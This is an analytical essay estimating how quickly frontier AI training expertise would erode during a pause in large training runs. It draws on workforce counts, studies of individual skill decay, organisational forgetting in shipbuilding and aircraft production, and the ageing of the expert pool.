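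A computation threshold can also miss capable teams. Few people in the industry would say that DeepSeek lacked the relevant expertise, but DeepSeek-V3 fell well below the European threshold. The model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of the threshold.

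| Measure | Start | End | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | 52 (2016) | 4,500 (March 2026) | 62% | 17 months |
| Anthropic staff | 85 (early 2023) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 200% | 8 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI division | 450–850 (2016) | 13,800–16,800 (2026) | 34–46% | 22–28 months |
| Names on landmark papers | 8 (2017) | 3,000 (2025) | 108% | 11 months |
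| Organisations above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 1 (2023) | 12 (late 2026, assumed) | 96% | 12 months |
| Models near the largest run | 3 (2017, trend) | 7 (2026, trend) | 11% | 6.6 years |

### Job titles that changed meaning

Counts based on how people describe themselves are the least trustworthy. The number of LinkedIn profiles of AI professionals rose by about two-thirds, from 22,000 in 2018 to over 36,000 by April 2019 (VentureBeat, 2019). The number of people publishing at 21 leading AI conferences had risen by only 19% between 2017 and 2018, to 22,400. The periods differ, and not everyone who does the work publishes, but a gap that wide suggests that many people had started to describe existing skills as AI.

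In LinkedIn's data on skills and job functions, the number of researchers with machine-learning skills at five companies rose 27% from June 2019 to June 2020 (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*). The same study found no matching increase in the industry's AI publications. The companies may have become more secretive, or their researchers may have added a fashionable skill to their profiles, but we can't tell which from the count.

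Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) sampled 1.6 million people from the "AI talent pool" of 31 countries and sorted them into non-technical staff, software developers and deep-learning specialists. The inclusion of non-technical staff shows how much the term "AI talent" has broadened since Element AI was looking for PhDs.

### New graduates

The supply of graduates has grown much more slowly than any of the companies. The best official figures come from the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025. The council classed 154 of 2,320 fields of study as relevant to AI software or hardware. It used fields of study rather than current jobs so that it could include people who are able to do AI work but are employed elsewhere.

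| American degrees relevant to AI software | Growth a year, 2015–2022 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 8.2% | 8.8 years |
| Master's | 8.5% | 8.5 years |
| PhD | 2.9% | 24 years |

The council calculates that job advertisements asking for AI software skills grew by an average of 31.7% a year over the same period. But it also says they rose by 257% between 2015 and 2023, which is only about 17% a year. Either advertisements fell by nearly half in 2023 or the 31.7% is not a compound rate. At either rate, demand grew faster than the number of graduates.

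Universities couldn't easily expand their doctoral programmes. Applications to Berkeley's programme in electrical engineering and computer science rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, but the yearly intake grew only from 10 to 38, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues. Many people in the field blamed companies for hiring away the professors who would have taught new students.

If the world's frontier technical staff grew by 40% in a year to reach 7,500, developers must have added about 2,100 people, on top of replacing anyone who left. American universities awarded 1,689 PhDs in artificial intelligence (205) and computer science (1,484) in 2022, too few to fill the added positions even if every graduate had joined a frontier developer.

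So the developers must have found many of them elsewhere. Some came from other countries' universities, and the council found that China's output of relevant bachelor's degrees and PhDs was growing faster than America's. Others switched from neighbouring fields. Start-ups were already hiring physicists and astronomers in 2017, according to Gulf News, while Google and Facebook taught deep learning to their existing engineers. OpenAI has hired researchers straight out of high school. The companies have expanded despite the slow growth in PhDs, which suggests that much of the training happens at work.

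The American supply also depends on immigration. Non-citizens earned 59% of AI-relevant PhDs in the United States in 2022. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that about 80% of PhD graduates in these fields have historically stayed in the country. A change in visa policy could alter that within a few years.

### Leaders and the people around them

The number of people who could lead a frontier run has probably grown much more slowly than the number who work near one. In 2017 about three organisations were near the frontier. If each had five capable people for each of six major parts of the work, as assumed for 2026, there were 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 lead experts. The same calculation for today's 12 developers gives 360, a fourfold increase in nine years, or about 17% a year.

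Frontier technical staff have probably grown more than sevenfold. OpenAI and Google's two AI groups together had 450 to 850 people in 2016, most of them presumably researchers and engineers. Adding Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and a few others might bring the total to about 1,000. Growth from 1,000 to 7,500 is about 25% a year. By these estimates, the developers gained 6,500 technical staff and 270 potential leaders, or one potential leader for every 24 technical staff.

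The estimate of 90 leaders in 2017 is generous in one respect, because it counts people who could lead the largest training runs of that time. Nobody had yet trained anything like a current model, and some of the six parts, such as post-training, barely existed in their present form. Those of the 90 who stopped then would have a lot to learn now.

The number of large runs also limits how many people have had the chance to lead one. Epoch AI's trend line implies about 47 models near the frontier between 2017 and 2026. With six leaders each, that makes roughly 280 positions, and many people must have held more than one. If there are about 350 lead experts, a good share of them have so far served only as deputies.

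In 2017, Tencent put the top tier at fewer than 1,000 people. Industry insiders gave the same figure in 2024 and 2025, though the field had grown enormously by then. Most likely, people making these guesses have in mind a small elite within whatever field exists at the time, so their guesses don't rise as the field grows.

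## How fast does one person's skill fade?

The counts so far cover people who are currently doing this work. If a pause stopped frontier training for years, most of them might be willing to return, but each would be somewhat worse at it. No known study has measured how quickly the ability to train a large model fades, and studies that test programmers or engineers before and after a long break are hard to find. Any estimate has to come from studies of other skills, such as typing, first aid and teaching.

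### What reviews of skill decay found

For many years the standard source was a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles that measured performance before and after a period without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they found skill barely changed within a day but fell by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. A drop that large would take an average performer to about the 8th percentile of the group's original scores.

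The figure for gaps of more than a year comes from only three results, and Tatel's table of the 1998 findings lists the loss as 1.27 rather than 1.4. About half of all the results came from gaps of a week or less.

Tatel's own meta-analysis was much larger, with 1,352 results from 457 sources. It covered only skills with a physical component, many of them medical or sporting. Tatel fitted a straight line to the loss after a gap of t months. For tests of accuracy, in standard deviations, it was:

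loss = 0.25 + 0.08t

Tests of speed, and tests that combined speed and accuracy, showed a slower loss of 0.06 a month. Tatel then compared these losses with how much people had gained from training.

| Type of test | Gain from training (standard deviations) | Share of gain left after 6 months | Share left after 12 months | Months until none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 52% | 20% | just over 15 |
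| Speed | 1.89 | 72% | 52% | just over 27 |
| Combined | 2.47 | 61% | 46% | about 30 |

In a version of this work published as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), Tatel and Ackerman found that people lost half their gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the combined tests.

If engineers forgot at these rates, a three-year pause would wipe out what they had learned. But the loss can't keep growing at a constant rate for long. After ten years, it would reach nearly ten standard deviations in accuracy, more than six times what people had gained. Only 14 of the 493 gaps in the main analysis were longer than a year, and Tatel excluded the two longest, of five and ten years, because they would have distorted the calculation. The studies also measured loss from the end of initial training, whereas a frontier engineer may have years of practice.

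Tatel thinks the rates could also be too low. If researchers report only the average of ten attempts at a test, that average includes some relearning during the later attempts. In 122 results, people did better after a gap of more than a week than before it, which forgetting would not produce. Some may have practised without telling anyone, or worked more slowly to make fewer mistakes.

### What goes first

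People seem to lose skill at fixed sequences of steps, such as a pilot's pre-flight check, faster than at continuous activities such as steering. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found this pattern. Tatel also found it in the combined tests, but not in tests of accuracy alone.

Emergency procedures are a particular worry because people rarely use them. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying. The nearest equivalent in model training is rescuing a run that has gone wrong, as the OPT-175B engineers had to. Someone who hadn't done this for five years might well forget how to choose a checkpoint, but they could look it up, whereas a person giving first aid usually has to act from memory.

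People retained their skill better on realistic and complicated tasks. Their accuracy fell by 0.11 standard deviations less per month on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, and by 0.06 less when they had occasional chances to practise. A pause that allowed small training runs would therefore probably preserve more skill than one that banned them.

Arthur and colleagues found that mental skills faded more than physical ones, and *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* linked greater mental demands to greater skill loss. Training a model is almost entirely mental work. However, some of the tasks in the 1998 review involved memorising nonsense syllables, which is a poor proxy for understanding why a neural network learns.

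Concepts and judgement probably last longer than memorised details because people keep using them in other work. For example, an engineer who spent the pause keeping a bank's computers running would still be working out why complex systems fail, but would have no reason to remember the settings for a 16,000-chip training run.

### Two curves that part after the first year

A forgetting curve gives the share of a skill, R, that is left after t years without practice. Two common forms are:

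exponential: R(t) = e<sup>−λt</sup>

power law: R(t) = (1 + t)<sup>−b</sup>

The constants λ and b set the speed of forgetting. If someone keeps 80% of a skill after one year, λ is about 0.22 and b is about 0.32. With these values, the curves give very different estimates of how much skill remains after a long break.

| Years without practice | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
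| 10 | 11% | 46% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 33% |

On the exponential curve, the person loses a fifth of their remaining skill every year. On the power-law curve, they lose a fifth in the first year, a fifth of the rest over the next two years, and a fifth of the new remainder over the following four.

A skill with many parts could plausibly fade at a slowing rate. If half of a skill faded by 35% a year and the other half by 5%, the person would still have 80% after one year and about 31% after ten, nearly all of it from the durable half. Each half would lose a constant percentage each year, but the percentage lost from the total would shrink as the fragile half disappeared.

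Tatel's data don't allow us to tell which curve is right. Curved lines fitted the results for speed and for the combined tests no better than straight ones. They fitted the accuracy results better, but only by implying that skill sometimes rose as the gap got longer, so Tatel rejected them. Laboratory research on memory has generally found that forgetting slows with time, which suggests a curve closer to the power law. But few experiments have lasted ten years, let alone thirty.

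### People who were out of work

Labour economists have studied longer gaps in more realistic settings. *Time out of work and skill depreciation* (Edin and Gustavsson, 2005) compares the scores of 622 Swedes who were tested in 1994 and again in 1998 on how well they understood and used everyday documents, such as medicine labels and printing forms. At the second test, 73 of them were out of work. The paper estimates that a year out of work moved a person about five percentiles down the distribution of scores.

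That loss is about 0.14 standard deviations a year, while Tatel's rate for accuracy is nearly one. The two aren't strictly comparable, because scores vary more across a whole population than within a group of trainees, and people without a job still get some practice from reading letters and filling in forms. But the gap is large enough to suggest that general abilities in occasional use fade far more slowly than a recently learned procedure.

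Edin and Gustavsson also could not rule out that people whose skills were already declining were more likely to be out of work, which could explain part of the Swedish result.

*Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2020) deals with that problem better by studying Greek teachers. Education graduates joined a waiting list for teaching posts in the order they received their degrees, so a slow examiner or a late oral exam could put one graduate well behind another of similar ability. The study used these chance delays to measure the effect of waiting. Each extra year a teacher spent without a formal teaching job lowered their students' exam scores by 0.05 standard deviations.

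Part of that effect was experience the teachers missed by not working, rather than skill they lost. After separating the two, Dinerstein and colleagues estimated that inexperienced teachers lost 4.3% of their skill a year. A separate estimate, driven mainly by more experienced teachers, was 17.2% a year. A higher rate for them makes sense, since they have more skill to lose. The higher figure is less certain because it comes from data on only 22 schools, but frontier engineers are more like the experienced teachers.

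Other estimates vary just as widely. Dinerstein and colleagues cite one estimate of 6 to 8%, and another of 31% for white-collar workers who change industry.

### Getting it back

A lapsed skill usually takes less time to relearn than it took to learn. Psychologists call the difference savings, and measure it as:

savings = 1 − (time to relearn / time to learn)

Some of the earliest evidence comes from researchers who experimented on themselves. In a study published in 1906, Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. If those 11 days were enough to regain the old speed, relearning took 78% fewer days of practice than learning. Hill learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested how quickly the skill came back after 25 years, and again 50 years after first learning it, when he was over 80. Tatel reports that people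 in these early studies typically did worse at first after a break but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

If an engineer took two years to become good at running large clusters, savings of 78% would mean relearning took about five months. The typing studies involved very few people and a much simpler skill, so the real figure could be quite different. But it would be a mistake to treat an engineer who performs badly on the first day back as a beginner.

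Earnings after career breaks show a similar pattern. *Interrupted Work Careers* (Mincer and Ofek, 1982) followed married American women who left work and later returned. Their real wages were lower when they returned than when they had left, and the drop was larger after longer breaks. Their wages then grew relatively quickly, as we would expect if they were recovering old skills.

Wages are an imperfect measure of skill. Edin and Gustavsson calculated that the loss of reading and number skills explained only 16 to 29% of the wage penalty for time out of work. The rest could be due to the loss of more specialised skills, or to employers treating a career gap as a bad sign.

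### When the field moves on

Obsolescence is easy to confuse with skill decay, because both make someone less useful after a few years away. The teachers' losses in the Greek study were decay, because the curriculum and teaching technology stayed the same, whereas much of the loss in computing happens because the skills become obsolete.

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared American online job ads from 2007 and 2019. In 2019, 47% of ads for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that was absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. About 16% of the 2007 ads for these jobs asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, once a common tool for making animated websites.

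Such rapid change makes experience less valuable. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. In Deming and Noray's model, a worker's pay in year t is proportional to:

(H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)<sup>t − 1</sup>

Here H is what the worker learned in education, a is what they learn in each year of work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. If Δ is 10%, the second factor falls to 39% by the tenth year. If the field stops changing, Δ is zero and that factor stays at 100% however long the worker waits. The model has no term for forgetting, so it would need one to describe a pause.

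Workers in a changing field can keep their earning power even when a tool they use becomes obsolete. Deming and Noray cite a study which found that after Apple said it would stop supporting Flash, demand for Flash skills collapsed, but programmers' wages held up because they quickly learned other tools.

In AI, some knowledge seems to lose value within months. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces agreements that stop some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while still paying their normal salaries (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Paying someone to do nothing for a year makes sense if their knowledge will be much less useful to a rival by the end of it.

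But the knowledge that goes stale this quickly is probably about recent experiments and plans for the next model, rather than how to find a fault in a training run. Such an agreement also discourages people from leaving and temporarily keeps good researchers away from competitors, so it would have some value even if knowledge never went stale. It is therefore weak evidence of how much a person forgets in a year.

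If a pause stopped progress in the field, skills would mostly stop going out of date. The best training method known at the start would still be the best known ten years later, and an engineer who remembered it would be up to date. Someone who left AI in 2023 and returned today would find the work much harder than someone returning after three years in which nothing had changed.

If only the largest training runs were illegal, some skills would still become outdated, because chip designers and software developers would keep working and researchers could still improve methods on small models. A returning engineer might understand the old method perfectly but have to learn a new kind of chip.

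### How much would an engineer keep?

The studies of physical skills probably exaggerate how quickly frontier engineers would forget. Engineers have had more practice than most of the people in those studies, they can consult notes, and many would do related work during a pause. The Swedish and Greek studies are closer to the engineers' situation in these respects. But people read forms much more often than they run huge clusters, and nobody could practise running a huge cluster at home. Skills that depend on very large training runs would probably fade faster than programming or statistics.

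The table shows the estimated share of ability a typical member of the frontier technical staff would still have on the first day back, before any retraining. The estimates assume that the field has not advanced and that the person has done some technical work but no frontier training while away.

| Estimate | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 5% |
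| Middle | 80% | 45% | 35% |
| High | 95% | 85% | 80% |

The one-year figures come from the studies above. The low estimate is close to Tatel's results for speed and the combined tests, the middle estimate is close to the rate for experienced Greek teachers, and the high estimate is close to the rate for inexperienced teachers. The accuracy result of only 20% left after a year seems too pessimistic for people with years of practice.

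The later figures extend each one-year figure along a power-law curve and are rounded to the nearest 5%. They are much less certain, especially at thirty years, where there is almost no direct evidence and ageing could lower them further. They exclude the separate loss of team knowledge and any skill that engineers have already lost by leaving work to AI.

The later figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. If skill faded exponentially, the middle estimate would fall to 11% after ten years and to almost nothing after thirty.

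## How fast do organisations forget?

A restart would need teams, and a team can get worse at its work even if none of its members has forgotten anything. Economists have mostly studied this loss in factories and shipyards, where managers record how many hours each plane or ship takes to build. Their estimates range from no loss to a quarter of a firm's experience lost every month.

### Learning by doing

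In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright showed that aircraft took less labour to build as a factory built more of them. Engineers came to expect the labour per plane to fall by about 20% each time total output doubled. By that rule, the second plane takes 80% as much labour as the first, the fourth 64% and the eighth 51%. The usual formula is:

L = A × E<sup>−β</sup>

Here L is the labour needed for one plane, E is the firm's experience, A is the labour needed when E is 1, and β sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of experience cuts labour by a fraction 1 − 2<sup>−β</sup>, called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a β of about 0.32.

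In the original version, E is the number of planes built so far, so a plane finished twenty years ago counts as much as one finished last week. To allow for forgetting, economists let old experience wear off:

E<sub>t</sub> = δ × E<sub>t−1</sub> + q<sub>t−1</sub>

E<sub>t</sub> is the stock of experience in month t, and q<sub>t−1</sub> is the number of planes built the month before. The retention factor, δ, is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the firm forgets nothing and the model is the same as the original version.

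If δ is less than 1, the stock of experience at a firm that builds q planes every month levels off at q/(1 − δ). With a δ of 0.96, that is 25 months' worth of output, however long the firm has been in business.

### Wartime ships and a commercial jet

In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used this formula to study the American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Because the yards opened at different times and worked at different speeds, the researchers could test whether a yard's monthly output, given its workforce, depended more on recent experience than on older experience.

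It did, by a wide margin. The physicist César Hidalgo puts their estimate at a loss of 15 to 25% a month, in a 2025 book quoted in the online essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would have 3 to 14% of its experience left after a year.

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found slower forgetting at Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. The company supplied the direct labour hours for each plane, with complete records for 238. Demand was erratic, so output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year. This variation makes forgetting easier to detect, because under steady production a firm that learns quickly and forgets looks much like one that learns more slowly and forgets nothing.

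Labour per plane fell as expected until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then it rose again. An ordinary learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well, but left 45% of the variation unexplained over the whole series. Benkard's full model, which allowed for forgetting, a change of aircraft model and the pace of production, left only 7% unexplained.

The full model gave a retention factor of 0.96 a month, meaning that about 4% of accumulated experience was lost each month. Its β of 0.63 means that each doubling of experience cut the labour needed per plane by about 35%. In the same model, only about 70% of experience carried over from the original L-1011 to a shorter version introduced in 1978, so the first of the shorter planes needed about 25% more labour than another of the original type would have.

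### Why the estimates differ

Later researchers questioned how much of this was really forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used wartime records from the US National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as 3 to 6% a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years.

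The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters for a one-year halt. The last column uses Benkard's β of 0.63 throughout, so its shipyard figures are only illustrative.

| Estimate | Loss a month | Experience left after a year | Labour per unit, compared with before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple (ships) | 15–25% | 3–14% | 3.4–8.8 times |
| Benkard (aircraft) | 4% | 61% | 1.4 times |
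| Thompson (ships), as Hidalgo reports it | 3–6% | 48–69% | 1.3–1.6 times |
| Thompson (ships), lowest case | 0% | 100% | no change |

One reason for the gap is that the yards did not always build the same type of ship. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type needs more hours for a while, and a researcher who treats all ships as alike could mistake the extra hours for forgetting. Thompson had the data to control for the mix of ships. Benkard dealt with the same problem by separating the two versions of the L-1011. Without that step, the estimated retention factor was 0.952 instead of 0.960, which would leave 55% of the stock after a year instead of 61%.

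Unmeasured equipment may also make forgetting look faster than it is. An influential 1965 study by Leonard Rapping had credited the Liberty shipyards' rising productivity to learning. But *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) showed that at Calship, one of the largest yards, much of the increase coincided with more capital per worker and lower quality. Some of the ships developed fractures serious enough to endanger their crews. If a yard keeps adding cranes and welding gear, its recent months will look more productive than its early ones, and a model without data on equipment could wrongly estimate that old experience had lost its value.

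The aircraft result is also disputed. In *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue that simpler explanations work at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the cost of another airliner, the MD-80, as economists at McDonnell Douglas. Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?* that the two knew about disruptions outsiders had missed. For example, an airline with a grounded plane might demand a part from one still on the assembly line.

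Their model included strikes, parts shortages and grounded planes, and it closely matched the MD-80's costs without including any forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, forgetting mattered much less than Benkard had found. However, Lockheed's data on parts shortages weren't available, so they used a substitute, which makes this test weaker than the one on the MD-80, their own company's plane.

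They also looked at costs before and after strikes. Costs rose a little and soon returned to normal. The strikes are the closest these studies come to a complete halt, but they were short, and supervisors kept the line going while the workers were out, so we can learn little from them about what happens when everyone leaves.

Staff turnover probably explains some of the remaining differences. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers move into vacant jobs and displace junior colleagues when the company cut staff. One vacancy could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs, which left many workers new to their tasks even after years at Lockheed. A firm with a more settled workforce might forget more slowly.

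Most of these studies have data only on the firm, so they can't separate the effect of people forgetting from the effect of people leaving. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two by following individual paramedics at ambulance companies in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. They found that the companies lost twice as much experience to turnover as to the fading of individual skills. If AI laboratories are similar, keeping a team together during a pause would preserve more expertise than keeping its members in practice.

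### From one year to ten

With a monthly retention factor of 0.96, a firm that builds nothing keeps 61% of its experience after one year (0.96<sup>12</sup>) and 0.7% after ten (0.96<sup>120</sup>). Labour per plane is multiplied by (share kept)<sup>−β</sup>. With Benkard's β of 0.63, a one-year halt raises it by 36%, and a ten-year halt makes it 22 times as high. With a β of 0.32, which corresponds to the 20% learning rate that engineers used to assume, it rises by 17% after one year and nearly fivefold after ten.

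The ten-year figure can't be right for Lockheed, because it implies that after a ten-year break its workers would need more hours to build an L-1011 than workers who had never built one. The first L-1011 took about six times as many hours as the best one. If production had stopped at that best point, the formula would put the hours per plane back at the first plane's level in just under six years, and at more than three times that level after ten.

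The formula goes wrong because it removes the same percentage every month for ever. If forgetting slowed over time, as it seems to in individuals, much more would remain after ten years. The next table compares the two assumptions. Both leave 61% after the first year, and β is 0.63.

| Length of halt | Experience left, constant rate | Labour per plane | Experience left, slowing rate | Labour per plane |
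|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 1.4 times | 61% | 1.4 times |
| 3 years | 23% | 2.5 times | 38% | 1.9 times |
| 10 years | 0.7% | 22 times | 18% | 2.9 times |

We can't tell from Benkard's data which of these is closer to the truth. Lockheed built four planes even in its worst year, so it never stopped long enough to show how much a firm remembers after a decade without production. The breaks in controlled experiments are also too short. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study of individuals, tested gaps of up to 114 days.

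### What would an AI laboratory forget?

Argote points out in *Organizational Forgetting* (2013) that people leave organisations, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay. All of these could happen to an AI laboratory, but probably at very different speeds.

Shared code should last longest. It contains years of fixes, such as the one for the bug that kept crashing GPT-4.5's training run, and it stays on disk when the people who wrote it leave. OpenAI's estimate that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 suggests the company's software already contained much of what hundreds of people once had to work out. But those five to ten people would have been using that software every day, and they might do much worse after some years away from it.

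Debugging habits are more fragile. A team that trains large models learns which warnings to ignore, when to wake a colleague and what to check before restarting. Benkard cites the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who argued that organisations remember a routine mainly by using it. A laboratory that could train only small models would still use some of these routines, but would have little reason to practise those for faults that appear only across thousands of chips.

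Knowing whom to ask may disappear fastest, because it depends on particular people working in the same organisation. The engineers who designed GPT-4.5 spent months learning what their colleagues could and couldn't deliver. A successor could learn those colleagues' names from a staff list, but not whose judgement to trust about a strange network error.

A laboratory may forget more slowly than the aircraft results suggest. Benkard notes that researchers had found organisational forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which are all labour-intensive and have fairly high turnover. In industries that rely more on equipment, such as semiconductors, learning comes mainly from engineers making small improvements to the process. Training a model is closer to this kind of work, and many of the improvements end up in code.

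Laboratories also change their methods more often than Lockheed, which kept its process as stable as it could. A laboratory may change its data, software and chips from one model to the next, so some of its experience loses value even while it is still training models. A team that restarted after a pause could avoid part of that problem by first training its last model again.

No one has estimated a retention factor for an AI laboratory. As a rough guess, a laboratory that stopped large training runs but kept its staff together might lose 0 to 3% of its collective experience a month at first. A laboratory that closed would lose most of its working relationships at once, though it could recover some by rehiring the same people. In David and Brachet's model, people who leave never come back, so the model leaves out this kind of recovery.

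### Laboratories that lost their teams

OpenAI's head of research, Dario Amodei, left with several others behind GPT-3 to found Anthropic around the end of 2020. OpenAI still finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Anthropic didn't catch up until March 2024. OpenAI had kept its code, its computers and most of its staff. Anthropic also started with far less money, so we can't attribute the whole delay to lost team knowledge.

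Meta lost a larger share of a smaller team. Its first Llama paper, published in 2023, had 14 authors, and 11 of them had left by May 2025, some to found the French developer Mistral. Several left before Meta trained Llama 3, yet it was among the best models of 2024. Llama 4 was a disappointment in April 2025, but the departures are only one possible cause.

That summer Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and Meta said it had rebuilt its AI software from scratch in nine months. A company with enough money and computers can evidently replace much of a team in under a year.

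In March 2024 Inflection, a Californian start-up, released a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Instead of rebuilding, Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses and stopped competing to build the best models. Its remaining staff might have been able to train another such model, but we can't tell, because the company had changed its plans.

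None of these companies had to restart after the whole field had stopped. Meta could hire people who had been training frontier models at a rival a few weeks earlier. After a ten-year pause there would be no such people to hire, and every laboratory would be trying to rebuild its team from the same out-of-practice people.

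## How many experts would age out during a long pause?

By the end of a long pause, some of the people needed for a restart would have died or retired, and others would have settled into careers they didn't want to leave. One way to estimate how many would be unavailable is to treat today's frontier technical staff as a group that nobody joins and follow it for 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. The estimate depends heavily on the staff's current ages.

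### How old are they?

AI companies don't publish the ages of their research staff. The most detailed figures cover the 87 people OpenAI credited with ChatGPT. AMiner, a Chinese research database linked to the developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), gives the ages of 82 of them in its *ChatGPT team background research report* (2023). Of these, 28 were in their twenties, 50 in their thirties and three in their forties, and one was 60 or older. Their average age was 32. AMiner doesn't explain how it found the ages, but errors of a year or two would make little difference here.

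There is less evidence about Chinese teams. *Analyzing the research power behind ChatGPT* (Huang, 2023) reports that Zhang Jiaxing, a scientist at China's IDEA Research Institute, said the main researchers on the institute's language-model team were born in the 1990s. That would have made them 33 at most.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) disputes DeepSeek's reputation for succeeding with young, inexperienced researchers. It found that the median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. The median for authors credited on OpenAI's o1 model was 6.

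However, citation counts are a poor guide to age. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution found that the median citation count among DeepSeek's authors had risen from 249 to 681 in about a year. The group had gained members in that time, but its existing members were only about a year older.

The workforce has probably aged since 2023. The people who built ChatGPT would now be nearly 36 on average, and American AI developers ask applicants for several years of experience. The wider technology industry has also been hiring fewer young people. At large public technology companies, the share of staff aged 21 to 25 fell from 15% in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025, according to the pay-software company Pave in Fortune (2026).

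The right-hand column below is an estimate that allows for this ageing and for experienced engineers who have joined from elsewhere in the industry.

| Age | ChatGPT contributors, February 2023 | Frontier technical staff, late 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 34% | 25% |
| 30–39 | 61% | 50% |
| 40–49 | 4% | 20% |
| 50 or over | 1% | 5% |

The estimate implies an average age of about 36, which is young for a technical profession. Americans with engineering doctorates had an average age of 49 in 2013, according to *Recent trends in the U.S. Behavioral and Social Sciences Research (BSSR) workforce*. If their ages were spread evenly around that average, half of them would reach 65 within 16 years.

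### Deaths and retirement

The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* shows how many Americans out of 100,000 born would reach each age at the death rates of 2023. For example, 96,051 men would reach 35 and 88,436 would reach 55, so a 35-year-old man has a 92% chance of surviving a 20-year pause. For the whole group, the share still available after t years is:

share = sum over ages x of w<sub>x</sub> × l<sub>x+t</sub> / l<sub>x</sub>

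Here w<sub>x</sub> is the share of the group aged x at the start, and l<sub>x</sub> is the number in the life table who reach that age. The sum leaves out anyone who has reached retirement age. The calculation spreads people evenly within each age band, with the youngest aged 23 and the oldest 64.

It also assumes that 80% of the group are men. Men made up 90% of the ChatGPT contributors and 74% of new hires for AI roles in the United States in 2025, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Assuming an all-male group would change the estimate after 20 years by less than a percentage point.

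| Length of pause | Still alive | Alive and under 65 | Alive and under 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| 20 years | 91% | 79% | 87% |
| 30 years | 80% | 44% | 65% |
| 40 years | 63% | 6% | 20% |

Deaths and retirement would remove only about a fifth of the group in the first 20 years, even if everyone retired at 65. The steep fall would come later, because half the people in the group are now in their thirties and would turn 65 between about 25 and 35 years into the pause. Deaths make much less difference than retirement. If nobody died, 7% of the group would be under 65 after 40 years instead of 6%.

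The life table probably overstates the number of deaths because it covers the whole American population, and well-paid graduates tend to live longer than average. It also holds death rates at their 2023 level for the whole pause. A more precise calculation could use the projections for future years in the Social Security Administration's *Period Life Tables*, but retirement would still account for most of the losses.

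Working until 75 instead of 70 would almost double the share of the group still available after 40 years, to 38%. This is plausible for desk work, since American men who reach 70 live another 15 years on average, and women another 17. Some retired engineers could also advise a new team without returning to full-time work.

The people left after 40 years would be those with the least experience when the pause began. Everyone still under 70 would have been under 30 at the start, and many of them would have worked on only one or two frontier models.

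Lead experts would age out sooner, because they are probably older than the people they lead. Suppose 55% of them are in their thirties, 35% in their forties and 10% in their fifties or early sixties. With retirement at 65, about two-thirds of the 350 lead experts would remain after 20 years and a quarter after 30. None would remain after 40 years, even with retirement at 70.

### How many would change career?

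Career changes would shrink the pool of experts sooner than old age would. *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) reports that the time it took for half of the scientists who entered a field together to leave it fell from 35 years in the 1960s to only five by the 2010s.

At a constant rate, a half-life of 35 years means losing 2% of the group each year, and a half-life of five years means losing 13%. At the faster rate, the group would shrink to 6% of its original size in 20 years, even before counting deaths and retirements.

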